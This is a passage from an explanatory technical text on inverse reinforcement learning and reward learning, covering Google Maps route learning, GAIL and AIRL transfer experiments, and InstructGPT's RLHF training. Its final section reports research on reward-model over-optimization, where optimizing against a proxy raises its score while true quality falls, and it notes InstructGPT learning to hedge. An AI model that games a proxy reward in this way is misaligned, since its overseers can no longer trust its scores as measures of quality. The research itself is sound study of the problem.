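| 1 | Bayesian IRL | They choose each turn according to the best route that follows it |
| 10 | None (the best setting for RHIP) | They weigh all options for ten turns, then take the best route |
| Infinite | Maximum entropy | They weigh all complete routes |

An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows why these assumptions matter. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses one turn at a time splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

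With H = 10, RHIP trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may choose routes this way, thinking carefully about the next few turns and only roughly about the rest.

RHIP is faster partly because it starts from better values. The original maximum-entropy method starts with a value of minus infinity everywhere except the destination, and takes many rounds to spread values outward from there. RHIP starts by giving each road the value of the best route from it. In the three-route example, this starting value is −1, close to the final −0.59.

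A finite horizon also protects RHIP from a failure that Barnes and colleagues observed in the maximum-entropy method when costs were close to zero. In a network where every road leads to two others and each road costs c, making routes one road longer doubles their number and multiplies the weight of each by e^−c. Unless c is greater than about 0.69, the total weight of routes never shrinks as they get longer, and the model predicts that drivers will wander forever. The researchers could keep the maximum-entropy method stable only by choosing its settings carefully.

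### Half of the routes matched exactly

Training the worldwide driving model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. Barnes and colleagues compared its routes with those of two systems that did not learn from trips. One chose the fastest route, and the other, the hand-designed baseline, added manually tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The main measure was the share of trips on which the system's top route exactly matched the driver's.

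| Test | Fastest route | Hand-designed baseline | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 0.3891 | 0.4283 | 0.4958 |
| Driving, nine metropolitan areas | 0.4034 | 0.4274 | 0.5030 |
| Two-wheelers, nine metropolitan areas | 0.4506 | 0.4475 | 0.5564 |

Worldwide, the share of exact matches rose by almost 7 percentage points. Barnes and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, though the figures in the table give 15.8% and 24.3%. The two-wheeler result comes only from the nine metropolitan areas, although Google's announcement describes both improvements as global. For two-wheelers, the baseline with hand-tuned penalties did slightly worse than the fastest route.

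Exact match is a strict measure, since a route with one different side street among 100 segments counts as a failure. The overlap between the two routes, a more lenient measure, rose from 0.6907 to 0.7208 worldwide. Neither measure shows whether people would have been happier with the new route. Barnes (2023) reports "intuitive wins" for users in live experiments but gives no figures.

### Individual roads mattered more than the neural network

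The researchers also tried RHIP with several kinds of reward function in the nine metropolitan areas. The simplest was a weighted sum of road features, and another was a small neural network with two hidden layers. A third, the sparse linear reward, gave every connection between road segments its own adjustable number. A penalty pushed these numbers toward zero unless nonzero values helped explain the trips.

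| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,900 | 0.4552 | 0.4943 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 0.4626 | 0.5000 |
| Sparse linear | 360 million | 0.4926 | 0.5408 |
| Neural network and sparse linear | About 360 million | 0.5030 | 0.5564 |

For driving, replacing the linear reward with a neural network added less than 1 percentage point to the score. Combining the network with the sparse reward added 4 more. The choice of IRL algorithm made less difference, except that maximum margin planning did clearly worse. With the combined reward, the maximum-entropy method scored 0.5007 and RHIP 0.5030. Barnes and colleagues call RHIP's lead over the next-best method statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They consider the test conservative because all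 the methods were tested on the same trips.

Some of the corrections in the sparse reward made up for map errors and had little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The hand-designed costs sent people on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and training gave it a large positive correction. In Spokane, Washington, the map showed a road as open to cars although flexible posts blocked it, and training gave that road a large penalty.

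These corrections improve the routes, but they make the learned rewards a poor description of what drivers want. If Google fixed the Nottingham map without retraining the model, the learned correction would remain and could set the road's reward too high. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect people's true preferences, because the demonstrations are imperfect. Outside researchers cannot check how common this is, because Google cannot release the trips for privacy reasons.

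### Why Google learned a reward instead of a policy

Route recommendation is like the corridor with a goal that moves at every request, while drivers' preferences stay much the same.

With S states and A actions, a reward table needs about SA entries, and a policy table that covers every destination needs about S²A. Google's road network has about 360 million connections between segments, so a reward table needs about that many entries. A policy table for 200 million destinations would need about 72 quadrillion.

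A reward function also takes less computation to use than a policy. Google can run the reward model once for every road, store the results and prepare shortcuts through the road network in advance. When someone asks for directions, a fast search uses the stored results to find the best route without running a neural network. A policy network would have to run at every turn, or about 100 times for an average drive.

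The comparison of table sizes somewhat overstates the case, because nobody would store a policy for the whole world as a table, and a goal-conditioned policy network could be far smaller. Barnes and colleagues did not test such a network, so their results do not show how accurate it would have been. Their argument about the computation needed to answer requests still applies to one.

They also rejected the simpler option of using a learned reward to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already offered. This would have scaled easily, but the driver's actual route was often not among them.

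### Few problems are as convenient as roads

Several conditions that made IRL practical for Google are missing elsewhere. The transitions are known in advance from the map, and a turn always leads to the same road. Dijkstra's algorithm finds an optimal route with little computation, both during training and afterward. Millions of people produce demonstrations without extra effort. Training also began from the hand-designed costs, so the model only had to learn improvements to a system that already worked.

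Controlling a car in traffic is harder than choosing a route, because the car's possible movements are continuous and other drivers react to it. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe DriveIRL, a planner that the self-driving company Motional tested on a real car in dense city traffic. It generates a varied set of possible paths, removes unsafe ones with a simple filter and scores the rest with a model trained by maximum-entropy IRL on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Ranking a limited set of options, which Google rejected for routes, is a reasonable compromise when no exact planner exists.

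Robots that navigate without a map must also work out from their cameras what the ground is like. *CREStE* (2025) trains a network to assign a reward to each place in a view from above, and the robot uses these rewards to plan a path. After a first round of IRL, the researchers look for planned paths that fit human preferences poorly. An operator then picks out bad alternatives, and a second round of training uses these along with the original demonstrations. The bad examples reduce the ambiguity of IRL by ruling out rewards that fit the good paths equally well.

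Research on routes continues, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews IRL and imitation methods for predicting which routes and activities people choose. There is much less evidence of everyday commercial use. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), many reinforcement learning papers that describe their results as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. The deployments it documents usually replace one narrow component and keep the system around it. Google's project does the same, feeding learned road costs into a conventional route search. The survey's criteria also include evidence of how a deployment's effects were measured. Google's public account is incomplete on this point, because it mentions live experiments but reports only how well the routes matched past trips.

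## Simulated robots tested whether a learned reward transfers

The main argument for learning a reward is that it should still work after changes that break a policy, as in the corridor with the crate. Google's learned reward worked for trips that no driver had demonstrated, but the road network stayed the same. Robotics researchers tried a harder test in simulation. They learned a reward in one environment, then moved a wall or disabled two of the robot's legs, and checked whether the reward could still train a good policy.

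Researchers can use the same demonstrations to train a robot in at least three ways. Behavioral cloning copies the expert's actions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behavior from the expert's. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works similarly, but its second network contains a reward that researchers can extract and reuse.

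### Small copying errors add up

Behavioral cloning, which AlphaGo's training began with, needs no practice in the environment, but the policy learns only about situations the expert encountered. If a cloned driving policy steers slightly wrong, the car drifts toward the edge of the lane, where the expert rarely drove, and the policy becomes more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose an episode has H steps, each correct action earns one point, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and earns nothing afterward. The chance of a mistake during the episode is roughly ε × H, and the first mistake loses about H/2 points on average, so the expected loss is roughly ε × H × H/2. With ε = 0.001, the policy loses about 5 points in 100 steps and about 19 in 200. If it could recover immediately, it would lose 0.1 points in 100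 steps and 0.2 in 200.

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss is at most on the order of εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case without knowing the environment's transitions in advance. That includes DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert says what to do in the states it reaches. DAgger helps when mistakes are recoverable. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), its bound then grows with μH instead of H², where μ limits the loss from a single mistake.

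For robots with continuous movements, errors can grow faster or slower than quadratically. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that they can grow as fast as 2^H, and that predicting several actions at once reduces the problem. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds only linear growth when small disturbances die out on their own and the policy changes smoothly with the state. The quadratic bound is therefore a reason for caution about long tasks, but it does not predict how a particular robot will perform.

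### GAIL leaves only a policy behind

One way to avoid compounding errors is to let the policy practice and compare its whole behavior with the expert's. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this, but Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned the need to learn a reward when the aim is to imitate. The reward takes a lot of computation to learn and still doesn't specify which actions to take.

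"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" (GAIL) proved that running inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and then reinforcement learning amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, which records how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. A learner can match these frequencies directly. GAIL does this with a method borrowed from image generation, in which one network produces examples and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones.

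Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, which swaps D and 1 − D.) Training the discriminator maximizes

E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_policy[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

The policy receives a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is high when its behavior looks like the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks.

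For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_policy)

where ρ is the frequency of the state and action. Suppose the expert brakes at a certain corner in 8 of every 1,000 steps and the policy in only 2. Then D = 0.8, and braking there earns a reward of about 1.61. As the policy learns to brake more often, D falls. When the frequencies match, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69, and the same is true of every other action the expert takes. A new policy trained on this final discriminator would have no reason to prefer one of these actions to another. The discriminator was useful only for comparing the expert with a policy that had not yet caught up.

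GAIL imitated experts well when Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. When the task was to make a humanoid walk, behavioral cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested. However, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task, and GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

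### AIRL puts a reward inside the discriminator

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, keeps the reward. It uses the maximum-entropy model from the Google Maps case, where the probability of an episode is exp(R)/Z. Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible episode, which is impossible to compute for a robot with continuous movements. Guided cost learning estimates Z from episodes that the current policy produces, dividing each episode's exp(R) by its probability under the policy to correct for some episodes being produced more often than others. The method alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy, so that the sampled episodes have high reward.

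Finn and other colleagues later rewrote this method as a contest between a policy and a discriminator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the rewritten version learned poorly because it scored whole episodes, which made its estimates noisy. Their method, AIRL, scores single steps. Its discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

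where π(a | s) is the policy's own probability for the action and f is a neural network. The policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

AIRL's discriminator D also ends at 0.5, but f is still higher for actions the expert takes more often. When D is 0.5, exp f equals π, which by then matches the expert's policy. An action the expert takes 90% of the time therefore has f = log 0.9 ≈ −0.11, and one it takes 10% of the time has f ≈ −2.30.

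This f is a valid reward in the original environment, but it mostly reflects what the expert did. It is the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the expert's usual behavior in that state. Fu and colleagues needed to separate the goal from the expert's way of reaching it.

### Why a correct reward can stop working

The difficulty comes from potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, the potential, and define a new reward

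r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the added terms cancel in pairs. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters state s′ and loses Φ(s′), discounted by one more step, when it leaves. If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the optimal policy doesn't change, and a learner can't distinguish r from r′ using demonstrations of optimal behavior.

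The corridor of four cells shows how this causes trouble. Take the values computed earlier as potentials: 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 3, and 0 for the goal in cell 4. With γ = 0.9, stepping right from cell 2 gives a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. The full set is:

| Shaped reward | Left | Sideways | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | −0.081 | −0.081 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | −0.171 | −0.09 | 0 |
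| Cell 3 | −0.19 | −0.1 | 0 |

Going right is still the best choice everywhere, but the goal no longer appears in the table. The table now penalizes every action except "right", like the mistaken reward that an observer of the corridor might infer.

Suppose someone rewires the agent so that "right" moves it left and "left" moves it right. With the original reward of 1 for entering cell 4, the agent would learn to choose "left". But the table gives a return of about −0.39 for the three "left" actions that reach the goal from cell 1, and 0 for choosing "right" forever. An agent trained on the table therefore keeps choosing "right", which pushes it against the left wall, and never reaches the goal.

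The shaping formula would still work after the rewiring if someone recalculated it with the new next cells, because the potentials would cancel again. The table fails because it stores the old results under the actions' names.

### When AIRL's reward should transfer

The final version of AIRL splits f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward and h is the potential. Because g receives only the state, it cannot reward an action for being the one the expert chose. The potential h can absorb the shaping, and researchers discard it after training. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the value function plus a constant, if several conditions hold:

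- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action has a predictable result, with no chance involved.
- Training succeeds, so that the policy matches an optimal expert.
- The environment connects its states in a particular way. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of links must join every pair of states.

The last condition fails if, for example, the agent always alternates between two groups of states. The learner could then add a different constant to the rewards in each group without changing the behavior.

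Adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best when an agent controls how long an episode lasts. In the corridor, adding 0.2 would make wandering forever worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, more than going to the goal. This problem doesn't arise for the simulated robots if their episodes have a fixed length.

Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it works under all possible dynamics (rules for how actions change the state).

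### A moved wall and two disabled legs

In the first transfer experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The only way past a wall was on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the second, a four-legged simulated robot called an ant learned to run forward, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The expert demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, which the researchers hid from AIRL.

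For each learned reward, the researchers trained a new policy in the altered environment. They transferred GAIL's policy without further training, since GAIL has no reward to reuse. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

| What was transferred | Altered maze | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
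| AIRL reward based on the state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward based on the state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward (for comparison) | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward in the maze. The ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forward and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations, but it scored less than half as much as the ant trained on the true reward.

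The comparison with GAIL is uneven because AIRL's policy could practice with the disabled legs, unlike GAIL's. But practice does not explain the whole difference, since a new policy trained with the state-and-action reward still failed both tests.

Making the reward depend only on the state lowered performance in the original environments. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version of AIRL scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted version and 1,642.8 for GAIL.

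Other researchers have repeated the transfer tests with mixed results. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), state-only AIRL scored −8.07 in the maze and 175.51 with the disabled ant, compared with −4.98 and 432.66 for an expert trained on the true reward. The ant sometimes flipped over, and its true reward includes a penalty for forceful joint movements, which a state-only reward cannot include. A new method in the same experiments learned a reward from both states and actions and scored 348.43 with the ant. That result is consistent with the proof by Fu and colleagues, because the reward had to work for only one new body.

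The training algorithm also affects transfer. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version of AIRL that reuses old experience. This version imitated the original ant but failed to retrain an altered one. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports good transfer when the reward was learned with PPO, the policy-gradient method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and the new policy was trained with soft actor-critic. Learning the reward with soft actor-critic gave poor results. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used rewards saved at six points late in training to check that the successful combination did not depend on a lucky stopping point.

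### Rewards that fit only the demonstrations

AIRL's proof applies when training recovers the expert's behavior perfectly. But with a few demonstrations and a flexible neural network, the learned reward can be accurate along the expert's paths and useless elsewhere.

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a point that had to reach the center of a flat area. The four demonstrations together formed an X. AIRL learned high rewards along the X and low, nearly uniform rewards everywhere else, so a new policy that started away from the X got almost no guidance about which way to go. It still reached the goal after three times as much training, because the reward was highest near the center.

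Their alternative, BC-IRL, trains the reward through its effect on the policy. The policy first takes a training step using the current reward. The algorithm then compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states, and adjusts the reward so that the same step would have brought the policy's actions closer to the expert's. The policy visits states outside the demonstrations while it trains, so the reward has to give useful guidance there too. On the flat area, BC-IRL learned a reward that increased toward the goal from every direction.

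The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm that had to move its hand to a target. They provided 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 0.2 meters wide, then drew new targets from larger cubes. The table gives the success rates.

| Width of test cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | AIRL's old policy | GAIL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 89% | 88% | 86% |
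| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 38% | 37% | 35% |

The middle row strongly supports learning a reward. AIRL's reward trained a policy that succeeded 94% of the time, while the policies learned directly from the demonstrations succeeded less than 60% of the time. In the last row, the cube has about 21 times the volume of the training cube, and the policy trained on AIRL's reward did slightly worse than AIRL's old policy. The arm had not changed, so a reward can fail on new targets even when every action works as before.

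### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

More demonstrations would probably help the arm, but even unlimited data can leave some things about a reward unknown. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what those things are in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward is partially identifiable if the data rule out some rewards but leave several that fit equally well.

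Two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable when the expert chooses at random in the way maximum-entropy IRL assumes. One is potential-based shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either state averages 1, and so does a reward of 3 for A and −1 for B, so an expert would behave identically under both. If the environment changes so that the action leads to A only 10% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6. With larger differences between the rewards for A and B, the new average could be any number.

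Skalse and colleagues proved in general that a reward function that fits all the data is not guaranteed to transfer, even to a slightly different environment. Wherever the new transitions differ from the old ones, for any average reward there is a reward function that fits all the data and gives that average.

The result assumes that the reward may depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this second ambiguity disappears, though ambiguity from shaping can remain. The ambiguity is also harmless when training a policy in the original environment, because all the remaining rewards lead to the same optimal behavior there.

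### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching an expert in different environments can remove much of the ambiguity. An expert in the rewired corridor would choose "left", which rules out a reward for the action "right". *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a learned reward transfers to any dynamics if two experts in sufficiently different environments are both nearly optimal under it. A reward learned in one environment can also transfer to another if the two are similar enough.

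In November 2026, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues tested this idea in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, from either one environment or a set of ten. The researchers then measured the largest shortfall from the expert's performance across 1,000 new environments. Lower numbers in the table are better. "Evenly varied" means that rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of the ten training environments, and "unevenly varied" means that some pairs were much more alike than others.

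| Method | Training environments | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | Ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking each environment in turn | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation (one policy, no reward) | Ten | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, the learned reward did worse than behavioral cloning, even though the researchers optimized a new policy for every test. Varied demonstrations greatly improved IRL in the evenly varied set, but they also helped an imitation method that learned no reward. Some of the benefit credited to learning a reward may therefore come from better data.

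Choosing the environments well reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On 100 random mazes, the best version of the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert that cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the places it can reach all have the same reward.

These environments are tiny, and the learner knows how randomly the expert acts. Larger tests are less conclusive. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes reward transfer as unreliable when both the dynamics and the goal change. Its method learns separate representations of the two and does better on simulated robots, but needs some supervision in the new setting.

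### A new policy for every change

The experiments support the argument for learning rewards, because a learned reward can train behavior that no expert demonstrated, as the crawling ant shows. But it does this reliably only if the reward has a suitable form and the demonstrations cover enough of what could change. A state-only reward excludes many things people care about, such as the energy a robot uses or the force it applies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that economic applications rarely meet AIRL's conditions, because what people gain usually depends on their actions.

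Errors in a learned reward can also grow when it is used to train a new policy. The usual approach estimates the reward in one environment and then treats it as correct in the next. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) instead solve for the reward and the new policy together, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the reward estimate. They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment.

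Turning a transferred reward into a policy also takes practice. In the BC-IRL experiment, learning the point's new policy took 5 million steps, as many as learning the reward. In simulation this only takes computation, but a real robot with two broken legs would have to practice while damaged, or someone would need an accurate simulator of the damage. A robot whose policy was trained in advance on many kinds of damage could start walking immediately.

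## InstructGPT used a reward model trained on human comparisons

The rewards for Google's routes and for the crawling ant came from demonstrations, so someone or something had to do the task first. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged simulated robot, and a formula for a good backflip is hard to write. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on such judgments. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in much the same way.

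### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The system showed a person two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better one, called the clips equal, or declined to compare them. Meanwhile, the reward model was trained on all the answers so far, and the policy was trained with the reward model's predictions as its only reward.

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

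Christiano and colleagues also tested their method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents improved on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. The score rewarded only passing another car, which random exploration rarely achieved, but people also gave credit for any progress toward it.

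Labeling was cheap because people took three to five seconds per label and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the beginning, the reward model learned just part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

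### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison says which of two things is better, but a policy needs a number to maximize. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). This is the maximum-entropy rule for routes applied to two options. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a model of imperfect judgment. A person perceives each answer's score plus a random error and picks whichever total is higher. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly.

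Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the other. Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the person prefers the other answer, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31.

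The correction is also larger when the person's choice is more surprising. The gradient on each score has a magnitude of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that choice. With a step size of 1, scores of 2 and 1 would move to 2.27 and 0.73 if the person chose the higher-scored answer. If they chose the other answer, the scores would move to 1.27 and 1.73, which reverses their order. In practice the scores come from a network, so one comparison also changes the scores of similar answers.

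People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the responses were random. This changes the prediction of 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5% ≈ 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change it. The reward model also uses a single number to describe how good an answer is, so if half of the labelers love an answer and half hate it, the model can only learn a compromise.

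### Three stages of training

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. This training did not teach GPT-3 to follow instructions reliably, so it might continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to provide data on how the model should respond, then trained it in three stages, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

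The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with example answers for the network to imitate. This is behavioral cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The network's error on new demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but people still preferred the answers it gave after longer training. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes and used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

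The second stage trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which is faster than judging every pair separately. A ranking of nine answers gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons. At first the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, but each answer then appeared in up to eight separate updates and the model overfitted. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once stopped the overfitting and required only one pass through the network per answer.

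A language model needs only a small change to become a reward model. It computes a long list of numbers that summarizes the text so far, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers replaced this layer with one that outputs a single number and kept the weights in the rest of the network. The reward model therefore started with what the language model had learned about grammar, facts and style, and only had to learn from the comparisons which answers people like.

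The reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while the policies had 1.3 billion, 6 billion or 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues used the same size of reward model for all the policies because it saved computation and because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

The third stage used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with no new labels. Each episode consisted of one prompt and one answer, and the reward was

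r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π_SFT the supervised model from the first stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. If the policy has made an answer 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, that answer loses 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

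The penalty also determines the ideal policy. As Zeng and colleagues show, this policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the only two possible answers start out equally likely and score 2 and 1, the better one gets a probability of 73% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.2. When β is small, even small differences between scores have a large effect on the probabilities.

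### What PPO adds to REINFORCE

The reinforcement learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization). REINFORCE, which AlphaGo used, needs new samples after every update, and writing answers with a large language model is slow. PPO makes several updates from the same batch of answers and limits how far they can move the policy. With ρ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the batch was written, and A for its advantage over what the critic expected, PPO maximizes the average of

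min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1. The objective rises until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, then goes flat, so that batch gives the policy no reason to go further. This limit compares the policy with its own recent version. The KL penalty compares it with the supervised model, which stays fixed.

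InstructGPT's critic started from the reward model's weights and learned to estimate the return from an unfinished answer.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

In 2022, labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

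Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model, which had learned only from demonstrations, shows the reward model's contribution more clearly. InstructGPT won 73% of the time on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to supervised training, because InstructGPT had also learned from tens of thousands of rankings, and labelers could have spent the same hours writing more demonstrations.

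Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 needed. PPO training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on text like GPT-3's original training data.

Some of the labelers' habits seem to have carried over to InstructGPT. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several factors. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward humility, and the reward model learned to reward hedging.

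To test whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of its own labelers, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and of labelers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so by this measure the reward model predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would. But PPO searches for answers with high scores, including answers whose scores are too high, rather than sampling answers at random.

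### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality starts to fall. Measuring it with people would require a huge number of judgments, because they would have to evaluate the policy repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold model could then score the policies at every stage without more human judgments.

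They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, writes n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. These are the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" when the proxy had only 12 million parameters:

| Answers written | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
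| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

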